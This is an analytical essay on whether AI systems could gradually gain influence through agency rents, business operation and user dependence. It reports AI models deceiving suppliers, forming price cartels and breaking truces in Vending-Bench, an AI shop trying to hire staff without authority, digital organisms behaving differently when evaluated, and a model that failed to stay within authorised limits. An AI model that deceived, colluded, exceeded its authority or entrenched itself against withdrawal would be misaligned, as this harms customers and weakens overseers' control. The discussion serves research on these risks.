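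Thorstad's most useful point for the early stage is that a system could seek power without going to catastrophic lengths to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Something can also be useful for many goals without most agents pursuing it. Power in the theorem's sense would be useful to a system that wanted to save the whales as well as to one that wanted to rule the world. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk depends on systems pursuing power to catastrophic lengths, and that the theorem doesn't show they would.

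He also reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that advanced systems may tend to keep their options open but doubts that this would lead them to disempower people. Disempowering people might even close off options, for example by leaving a system with fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that AI would seek power in a harmful way without assuming something more definite about its goals.

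These objections weaken Christiano's account of the early stage less than his account of the ending. In the early stage, a system only has to prefer more work to less, which is as modest as Thorstad's wish for a salary. Almost any long-term aim could give it that preference. Explaining why it would go on to take control against people's will needs a separate argument, which the theorems don't provide.

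### Evidence from a training run

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model. Its developers released copies saved at many points in post-training, so researchers can measure how the model changed. RLVR is reinforcement learning in which a computer checks the answers, usually in maths or coding.

The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks. In one task, the model manages a team of three, one of whom falls ill on the first day. The model must report to a boss who may replace it if he thinks the project will be late. GPT-4o then rated each response from 0 to 1 for signs of behaviour such as deception or evading shutdown, and the researchers counted every response that scored at least 0.5.

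The rate was 25% after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 38% after preference training and 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% in the final version. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36% before these two stages to 22% after them, though the researchers didn't test the versions in between.

The final rate was no higher than the first, which counts against a simple version of Christiano's argument, in which reinforcement learning reliably makes models seek power. But Alparslan and colleagues note that maths and coding checks do little to reward pleasing people or gathering resources. Training on human approval is closer to what Christiano had in mind, and the rate did rise during the preference stage. However, the net change was only ten tasks, so the rise could easily be noise.

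The ratings are also not very reliable. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average, and on only 55% at the peak. The average rating, which went from 0.30 to 0.22, fell less sharply than the headline rate, and the abstract and main text give different p-values for the same comparison. Even better statistics wouldn't show whether a model had become less inclined to deceive or only less inclined to say it would, because either change would lower its rating.

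### Selection by customers and managers

Selection continues after training. A developer may train several versions of a model and release the one that testers like best. Firms try assistants from different companies and keep the ones that please customers and managers. Rival developers copy the assistants that sell well.

A system can gain influence without planning to. Suppose that two assistants do equally good work, but one ends each report by suggesting another job it could do. It might do this only because the people who judged its answers in training liked suggestions. If the two start with equal amounts of work, and this habit leads firms to give it 10% more each year while the other gets 5% more, it will be doing about 72% of their combined work after twenty years.

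Selection can even produce behaviour that looks cunning. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment with digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. The programs evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, stop their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resume it afterwards. They were much too simple to understand what an evaluation was, and the behaviour spread because the programs that had it survived.

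*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, objects that they rely on an analogy with evolution where they need evidence. The analogy is weak for AI products in several ways. Evolution works over thousands of generations and vast populations, while a few companies make the leading AI models and replace them often. Offspring inherit their parents' genes, but a new model may not inherit the old one's habits, especially if its developers have changed the training data. The market also selects products for what they do for the companies that sell them. A company would be glad to keep a product's habit of suggesting more work, because it brings in revenue, but would try to remove a habit of resisting the company's instructions.

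Training AI systems is more like breeding animals than like natural selection, because people choose which systems to keep and can choose for docility, as farmers did with cattle. But farmers could see which cattle were docile. The cattle didn't know they were being selected, so they had no reason to act tame only while the farmer was watching, as an AI system might.

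## Earning money by providing services

An AI system that does good work can earn a lot of money, but its customers pay the company that runs it. Christiano expected influence-seeking systems to earn money for themselves as well as for their owners. It's not obvious how software that draws no salary could get money, or anything like it, to spend on its own aims. Economists have studied a similar question about human workers, and their answer depends on what an employer can't observe.

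### What an agent can keep

In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who carries it out. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the example of a gold mine. A worker has a two-in-three chance of a big find if he works hard and a one-in-three chance if he doesn't, and the mine's owner can't see how hard he works. Suppose he would need $10 to make up for the effort of working hard, and he has no savings, so the owner can't fine him when he finds little.

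If the employer could watch the worker, she would pay him $10 to work hard. Because she can't, an idle worker can always blame bad luck, so she has to pay for results. Hard work raises his chance of a big find from one third to two thirds, so the bonus must be at least $30 to make the effort worthwhile. With a $30 bonus, a hard worker earns $20 on average for $10 worth of effort, and the extra $10 is his agency rent.

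Software doesn't get tired, but a system with an aim of its own would still have a reason to hold back effort. Computing time spent on its owner's task is time it can't spend on that aim, much as the miner gives up rest to work. The owner may also find the system harder to monitor than a miner. Rauba and colleagues point out that a system may have read material its supervisor hasn't, that its weights are very hard to interpret, and that its explanations may leave out much of the reasoning behind its decisions.

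An AI that provides a service could take more than the work requires without being paid a wage. Suppose an AI bookkeeping assistant needs $300 a month for software and asks for $500. It might also ask for permission to approve larger payments, on the grounds that suppliers hate waiting for the owner to sign. It might book more computing time than the ledgers require and use the rest for something else, or recommend suppliers whose records only it can easily read. The assistant would give a good reason for each request, and the owner wouldn't know enough to check it.

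An honest assistant might also ask for $500 if it estimates badly. The extra $200 is a rent only if it serves the assistant's own aims, and it adds to the assistant's influence only if the assistant can keep it. Many AI systems stop running when a task ends and keep nothing from it, so a system would need a way to carry its gains forward, such as a bank account or files that its successors read.

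### Do smarter agents take more?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argued that research on agency doesn't support Christiano's fear. He took Christiano to be predicting that AI systems would extract such large rents, and serve people so badly, that people would end up far worse off. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when, for example, they can hide more, results depend more on luck, few others could do the same job, or they can easily coordinate with one another. But economists haven't found that smarter agents are harder to manage. Their models typically assume agents who reason perfectly, and the rents in these models are usually modest. Hanson thought it plausible that rents would grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so that people would still gain as AI improved.

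Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who hires people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse by hiring more capable helpers, and Hanson suspected the child would do better.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong replied with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. In the kingdom of Ayutthaya, the ten-year-old king Athitayawong's main administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in places where institutions punish anyone who goes too far, so most of their research wouldn't apply to a powerful AI system if nobody could punish it for breaking a contract.

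Armstrong picked these cases because they ended badly, and he noted that advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. To count against Hanson, the evidence would have to show that children lost their thrones more often than adults, or that clever advisers were more dangerous than dull ones, and nobody in the debate had such figures. Hanson's evidence also has a gap, because a model in which every agent reasons perfectly can't show what happens as agents get smarter.

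There is a little experimental evidence. In the comments under Hanson's essay, Phelps and Ranson reported in 2023 that shopping assistants built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode what their users wanted. GPT-4, the more capable model, was less responsive to changes in who knew what. One wouldn't expect this if smarter agents were simply better at exploiting their users' ignorance. But both models are now very old, and the task was simple.

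In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the research on principal-agent problems and consulted several economists. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, the case that matters most for advanced AI. They also found that the results depend heavily on each model's assumptions, so a modest rent for the agent in one setting is weak evidence that the rent will be modest in another.

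When asked whether his story needed unusually high rents, Christiano said it didn't. AI systems would collect ordinary rents, and the main loss would come later, from how they used the influence they had built up. Similarly, if a gardener saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, the harm is terrible, but it isn't an agency rent.

This answer brings Hanson and Christiano closer together than they first appeared. Hanson had already granted that AI systems which received an income might save it and eventually control most of the world's capital, but he thought this was a different worry from Christiano's. They also agree that if the systems themselves became rich, it would be from rents. Hanson compared AI systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what the slaves earned beyond subsistence.

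The size of the rents therefore matters a lot. Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents would inevitably collect rents. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, asked why competition wouldn't remove them, since agents could keep underbidding one another until no rents were left. Carlier and Davidson admitted that they had overstated the point and now claimed only that AI systems *could* collect rents. They still thought that removing rents would take near-perfect competition.

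The mining example helps to answer Dai's question. A rival can't win the job by offering to accept a $20 bonus, because the owner knows nobody would work hard for it. Rivals could get rid of the rent only by paying up to $10 for the job, which workers without savings can't do. AI systems might face more competition than miners, because companies can copy a good system cheaply. But copies of the same system might also coordinate unusually easily, and Hanson said this is one of the things that make agents harder to manage.

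Carlier and Davidson also doubted Armstrong's point about contracts. They argued that people would soon realise if they couldn't enforce agreements with AI systems, and would stop using them. That seems right for systems that cheat early on, but customers would get no such warning from a system that kept every agreement until it could safely break one.

Hanson wasn't persuaded by the criticism of existing models. He said anyone can attack any theory by pointing out that its assumptions are unproven, and that the burden of argument falls on those who think AI is radically different from other agents. Most models assume the principal knows everything the agent could do, which may not be true of advanced AI. Hanson replied that real employers are often unaware of what their employees could do, and that economists would have every reason to study this if it caused important problems that existing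 models missed. Carlier and Davidson answered that a few economists had studied this, but that the conclusions of those economists' models followed so directly from the assumptions that readers learned little from them.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) accepts that agency theory describes the problem well, but doubts that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement employers rely on will work well on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they can act much faster and on a larger scale than people. Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, what it has to report, or whether it may delegate work to other agents.

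Christiano's early stage requires only that AI systems earn rents they can keep and build on for a long time. It doesn't require intelligence by itself to increase rents, and Hanson is right that nobody has shown that it does.

### From one percent to half

Suppose that AI systems steer a share $s$ of the world's wealth. If that wealth grows at a yearly rate $g$ and the rest grows at a rate $h$, the number of years until AI systems steer half of the total is

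$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1+g}{1+h}\right)}$$

If AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while the rest grows by 5%, they will hold half of the total in about 22 years. If their wealth grows by only 10% a year, this will take about 99 years. These numbers are meant to illustrate the effect of different growth rates and aren't a forecast.

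The starting share matters far less than the gap between the growth rates. In the faster case, starting with 0.1% instead of 1% delays the halfway point by only about 11 years. But the gap has to last for decades, which would be hard to sustain. A small investor who is good at spotting bargains might earn 30% a year for a while, but if AI systems already steered a quarter of the world's wealth, they would mostly be competing with one another for the same bargains.

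The calculation also assumes that the systems reinvest everything they earn. If their owners withdrew five sixths of a 30% return each year, the systems' wealth would grow by only 5% a year, and the AI share would stay at 1%. The calculation also treats the systems as a single group. If thousands of systems faithfully served thousands of different owners, nobody would control half of the world's wealth, even though AI systems managed it.

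In the faster case, the wealth that people direct toward their own ends nearly triples before the AI systems catch up. Christiano replied to Carlier and Davidson that people care about their fraction of influence over the future as well as their wealth. By that standard, people could lose something important even as they got richer. How bad this would be depends partly on whether they could trade peacefully with AI systems that owned property.

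### Who holds the money

At present, AI systems don't legally own anything. Winston Ma, who teaches law at New York University, explains in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) that an AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be sued or hold title to assets. He compares AI agents to human agents, whose actions within their authority bind the people they act for. OpenClaw is open-source software that lets users run agents that start on a timer and act while the user is asleep. If one of these agents buys something overnight, it does so in the user's name.

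An AI system can control money that it doesn't own. An AI agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. The shop advertises itself as "AI-owned", but according to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, the founders of Andon Labs, the company behind it, signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card. Luna decides what to buy, though Andon Labs can cancel the card. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs also formally employs the two full-time workers whom Luna hired, and guarantees their pay.

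Companies are now building systems that let agents pay for things more easily. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, describes several. The Agent Payments Protocol, led by Google, uses digitally signed "mandates", which record the limits a user sets at the start and the user's final approval of a particular purchase. In a dispute, these records should show what the user agreed to, but no court has tested them yet. US rules protect consumers against unauthorised transfers from their bank accounts, but it is unclear whether people authorise a transfer just by giving an agent access to their account, or what happens if the agent ignores their instructions.

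Cryptocurrency gives software more independence. Any person or program with a wallet's secret key can spend its funds at any hour and across borders, without a bank's approval. Developers can write spending limits into the code. But if only the software has access to the key, the software's owner may have a legal right to money they can't move themselves.

Regulation might even encourage companies to give up control over agents' payments. Klungness and colleagues think a platform that can pause, redirect or override these payments could face licensing requirements, even if it has that power only to prevent fraud. A platform that only carries out payments its users have authorised in advance is less likely to face them. A company that wants to avoid the cost of a licence therefore has a reason to build a system it can't interrupt. Users might still be able to interrupt the system, but they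 may not be watching it.

### Models that run businesses

A system can't collect much rent unless it can run a business competently, and until recently that was a serious obstacle. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how, in 2025, the company let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. Staff from Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, restocked the shop and, without telling the model, posed as its wholesaler.

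The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers, announced that it would stop offering discount codes, and was offering them again within days. For a while, it told people to pay into an account it had made up, which Anthropic treated as a hallucination rather than theft. Its other mistakes mostly gave money away, and a system trying to gather resources would surely have taken the $100. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too eager to agree to requests.

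By the time of Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025), the shop had newer models, better tools and a rule to research prices before quoting them. Loss-making weeks had mostly disappeared, and the shop had branches in New York and London. Anthropic still didn't let the model make payments itself, to ensure it always checked with a human before buying anything.

Anthropic also appointed a second AI as chief executive to impose some discipline. The chief executive approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two AIs nearly agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance. US law has banned such contracts since 1958, and the AIs dropped the plan when an employee told them this. The shopkeeper AI also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no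 authority to hire anyone.

The businesses were also tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales, not profits, of just over $14,000 across seven vending machines. According to Futurism, when Wall Street Journal reporters tested an AI-run kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

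Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by an AI agent called Luna, is more ambitious. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Andon Labs also has a café, where the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. But at the store, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports, Luna bungled employees' schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought was unlikely.

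In simulations, models have made much more money, often dishonestly. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model must deal with problems such as suppliers who try to take advantage of it, and the main score is an average over five runs. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned the $500 into about $8,000, and had fixed prices and misdirected its rivals while doing so.

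Later models didn't become steadily more or less honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that the model still joined some price cartels but showed none of the deception or power-seeking of earlier versions. It also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that both behaviors had returned. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival depend on it as a wholesale supplier so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

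Opus 5 followed in July. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that Opus 5 made the most money of any model when running a business alone, with an average final balance of $11,182. In a version of the test called Arena, several models compete in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes there and broke 11 truces with its rivals. It recognised that fixing prices might violate US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

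These cartels are relevant to Wei Dai's question because competition can't remove agents' rents if the agents agree not to compete. The models in Arena knew that their rivals were AIs, but not which ones. They broke truces, so they weren't very reliable partners, but human cartels often fall apart too.

How worrying this is depends partly on the instructions, which told the models to do whatever it took to maximize their bank balance. Some people argue that a trustworthy model would refuse to lie even then. Others reply that an honest person can bluff in a board game, and so can an honest model if it realizes that nobody real will get hurt. The models were pursuing a goal that Andon Labs had given them, and they couldn't keep the money after the year ended. Their conduct is therefore good evidence that current models will gather resources dishonestly when told to maximize profit, but much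 weaker evidence that they want resources for themselves.

An owner who wanted only profit might still choose the more ruthless model, so selection could favour influence-seeking without anyone intending it. Results so far are mixed on whether ruthlessness is more profitable. Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors and earned less. But in July's Arena round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000, and TechRepublic reports that GPT broke only two truces. A real business also risks lawsuits and losing customers for good, which should make honesty more profitable than it is in a one-year simulation.

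Whether an AI profits from dishonesty also depends on whether anyone notices it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how well people could judge an agent bargaining for them. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees $100 each, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then did all the haggling for a week without checking back with anyone. In the market that counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

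The researchers also ran three other versions of the market, and in two of them some people had the company's strongest model at the time while others had its smallest. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. It sold one broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

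People hardly noticed the difference. On a fairness scale where 4 meant balanced, they rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 on average and the weaker model's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. Neither model kept any of the money, so the difference wasn't an agency rent. But if people didn't notice losing $2.68 because their agent haggled badly, they probably wouldn't have noticed if the agent had quietly kept it.

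## Becoming hard to replace

An AI system can gain influence without keeping any money, because its users may come to need it. The owner of the shops could easily have dismissed the bookkeeping assistant in its first week. After a few years, dismissing it might cause more trouble than the owner was willing to accept, and the owner would then depend on it.

As the assistant takes on more work, the owner connects it to the bank, the tills and the suppliers' ordering systems. A human bookkeeper retires and the owner doesn't hire another. The remaining staff stop checking accounts by hand, and eventually nobody remembers why one supplier gets paid in two instalments. Each step saves money at the time, but it also adds to the owner's switching costs, which are what a customer must spend or give up to change providers. Here they include moving the records, hiring and training staff, and tolerating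 mistakes during the change.

### The hold-up problem

Switching costs let a supplier worsen its terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A party accepts worse terms because leaving would waste the money and effort it has put into the relationship. Suppose an AI system costs a firm $1 million more in total than a rival system would, but switching would cost $3 million. The firm stays because switching would leave it $2 million worse off.

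If the firm pays too much every year, it has to compare the cost of leaving with all the future overcharges it would avoid. Suppose the overcharge is $x$ a year for $T$ years, the interest rate is $r$ and leaving costs $S$. The firm gains by leaving if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{x}{(1+r)^t} > S$$

If the overcharge is $1 million a year and the interest rate is 10%, three years of overcharges have a present value of about $2.5 million, and four years about $3.2 million. The firm should leave if it expects the overcharge to last four years, but not if it expects three.

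A firm that depends on an AI system too much to leave might accept worse terms other than a higher price. For example, it might let the system approve larger payments without a signature, which would increase the system's influence more than an extra $1 million on the bill would.

Customers have some defences. A firm that anticipates the problem can insist on a long contract with fixed terms, and a rival supplier might offer to pay the switching costs to win its business. Suppliers also compete hardest for customers who haven't committed yet, so early discounts may make up for later overcharges. But these defences work best when the firm knows it is committing itself. An owner who decides not to replace a retiring bookkeeper may not think of this as a commitment to a software company.

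A business owner who switches from one company's AI assistant to another's no longer depends on the first company, but still depends on AI because the staff can't do the books without it.

### How much firms rely on AI

Official surveys suggest that most firms could still manage without AI. In a US Census Bureau survey, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). Those firms had 32% of the employees, since large firms use AI more. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put overall use at 17% to 20% up to early May.

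The share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. Among UK businesses with at least ten employees, the share rose from about 12% to 35% between September 2023 and June 2026, according to the UK's statistics office, the ONS. But only 10% of the businesses using AI said they used it extensively.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the US survey used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and since November 2025 has asked about any business function. Comparing results across that date will therefore exaggerate growth. Surveys of senior executives give much higher figures, with about 78% of US firms reporting some use of AI. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs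 surveyed 2,473 business owners who had attended its training programme and found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. Despite their different estimates, the surveys all show that most use is shallow.

None of these figures measures dependence directly. The US Chamber of Commerce came closer by asking small businesses how limits on access would affect them. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* reports that 78% of those using AI said limits would slow their growth, and 75% said limits would hurt their profits. However, the Chamber lobbies for businesses, and a business could profit from a tool and still find it easy to give up.

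Some early signs suggest that firms are employing fewer people who could take work back from AI. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers, ranging from dentists' offices to hedge funds. According to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, a Japanese account of the findings, automation had led to job losses at only two of the firms, but about two thirds had cut hiring because of AI, while ten said they had hired more. As Anthropic customers, these firms probably rely on AI more than most do.

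AI laboratories rely on AI much more heavily. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's figure for September. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's ability to review code has become the bottleneck.

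METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report in Argentina's Diario Popular, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and says METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. If the central figures are right, losing AI would slow Anthropic from twice its old pace to about 1.2 times, a 40% cut. However, the estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published version. Anthropic's researchers still mainly use the models as assistants.

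A laboratory's reliance on a model matters more than a shop's, because the laboratory is usually best placed to switch the model off. If doing so would slow the laboratory by 40% while its rivals kept their speed, it would have a strong reason to keep the model running.

### Whether professionals lose their skills

A firm can keep its staff and still become dependent on AI if they forget how to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing procedures done without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it with those in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma,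 a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software's prompts, but there are other possible explanations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure also didn't fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled.

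A newer trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

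| Doctors | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between individual doctors. The software helped them while they had it, and afterwards they performed about as well as they had before using it.

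This is reassuring, though it doesn't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Both studies also compare the same doctors at different times, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that such comparisons can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. It proposes giving a tool to teams in random order and testing them without it along the way.

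The evidence of harm is more consistent among people who are still learning. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that in Shen and Tamkin's study of 52 novice software engineers, those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed. People who ask for help may be weaker solvers to begin with, but how much they still reasoned for themselves mattered more than how often they asked.

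A firm might therefore lose its skills when its experts retire, even if they have forgotten nothing, because the people who should replace them have never done the work alone.

### Personal agents

Households could become dependent in a similar way. In 2026, several companies launched personal agents, which can buy things, send emails and make reservations through a user's accounts. They include Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet and SpaceX's Grok Bot, which compete with Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, Max von Thun argues that people will find these agents much harder to leave than chatbots.

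People can switch between chatbots fairly easily because the models behind them are increasingly interchangeable for most tasks. But a personal agent builds up a detailed memory of its user's preferences, which a rival would have to learn from scratch. It also has access to the user's bank, calendar and email, which the user would have to set up again for a replacement. Some companies also bundle their agents with products people already use, as Meta does with WhatsApp and Google with Android, and this can keep users even if the agent is mediocre.

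The argument is plausible, but these products are very new, and von Thun gives no figures on how many people have tried to leave them. He campaigns against monopolies, but he accepts that the market is still competitive. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* emphasises the opposite possibility, that agents will strengthen consumers by negotiating and cancelling services for them. An agent good at cancelling subscriptions could help its user move to a rival agent, if the company running it allows this.

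This lock-in mainly benefits the company. If Meta replaced the model behind Muse, the new model would get the old one's memories, permissions and users, so the old model would have gained nothing lasting by making the product hard to leave.

An AI system would also benefit if users needed that particular model and resisted a replacement. Users' attachment to GPT-4o, for example, led OpenAI to bring it back. A system would benefit too if a company relied on it for work that neither the company's staff nor another model could take over. Even a system that was replaced could benefit if its successors pursued the same aim.

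The developer's own reluctance to withdraw a system probably matters more than any of these. Suppose the developer of a popular agent sees ambiguous signs that it has started to ignore instructions. If withdrawing the agent would cost the developer a tenth of its revenue and leave customers unable to pay their bills, the developer has a reason to wait for clearer evidence. The delay would benefit an influence-seeking system even though nobody intended to help it.

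### Withdrawals and pauses in 2026

Several events in 2026 offer a rough test of whether users' need for an AI system already delays its withdrawal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Mishcon de Reya, 2026).

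Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that a narrow flaw doesn't justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. We would expect this kind of argument from a company whose product many people use, but it didn't delay the suspension.

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Some had paid for subscriptions just to use it, and the Vietnamese VTC News report *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* describes their trouble getting refunds. Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a plan within a few days of the launch. Some Americans said they had received nothing, while Europeans did better because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel.

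The model returned on 1 July with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they block the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stop harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. One testing group, BridgeMind, said the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, though IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody had verified this. After users complained, Anthropic postponed its plan to charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 from 8 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

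Users' need for the models may have affected which one came back first. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, before it lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defence against cyberattacks, so these partners had a good case for getting it back. They were also much easier to identify than Fable 5's users.

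*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI later held back some of its own work. Axios reported in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In September, according to the Associated Press, it paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI lost training time and a new product to sell as a result of these decisions. Customers had to wait for something better, but they didn't lose a tool they had built their work around.

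These cases count against any claim that AI is already too useful to withdraw, but they are easy cases. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short for many firms to have reorganised around it, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. It would be much harder to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had used for five years, if it had no close substitute and few remaining staff remembered the old way of working.

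### Keeping the ability to leave

Users can protect themselves without knowing a system's aims, because anything that makes it easier to stop using the system reduces the power that a greedy supplier or an influence-seeking system has over them.

Von Thun wants governments to require interoperability, so that people can easily move between agents. If a common format for memories and permissions cut the firm's cost of leaving from $3 million to $500,000, a supplier that overcharged it by $1 million in total would risk losing it. The drawback is security, since a file containing someone's habits and the means to reach their accounts would be very useful to a thief. Interoperability also doesn't help users who need to stop using AI altogether, or whose only alternatives have the same fault.

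Firms can also use several suppliers at once. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites a survey by the investment firm a16z in which 81% of large companies used models from at least three families. Using several suppliers would have made the suspension of Fable 5 less disruptive, but it requires firms to test and maintain several systems.

Keeping people able to do the work is harder. One law firm in Anthropic's interviews noticed that junior lawyers were learning less because AI wrote the first drafts, so it now has them correct those drafts with senior colleagues, which takes up the senior lawyers' time. Software could also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people's AI assistant came with feedback meant to make them think about their own learning. When they later worked without AI, they did about as well as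 people who had never had it.

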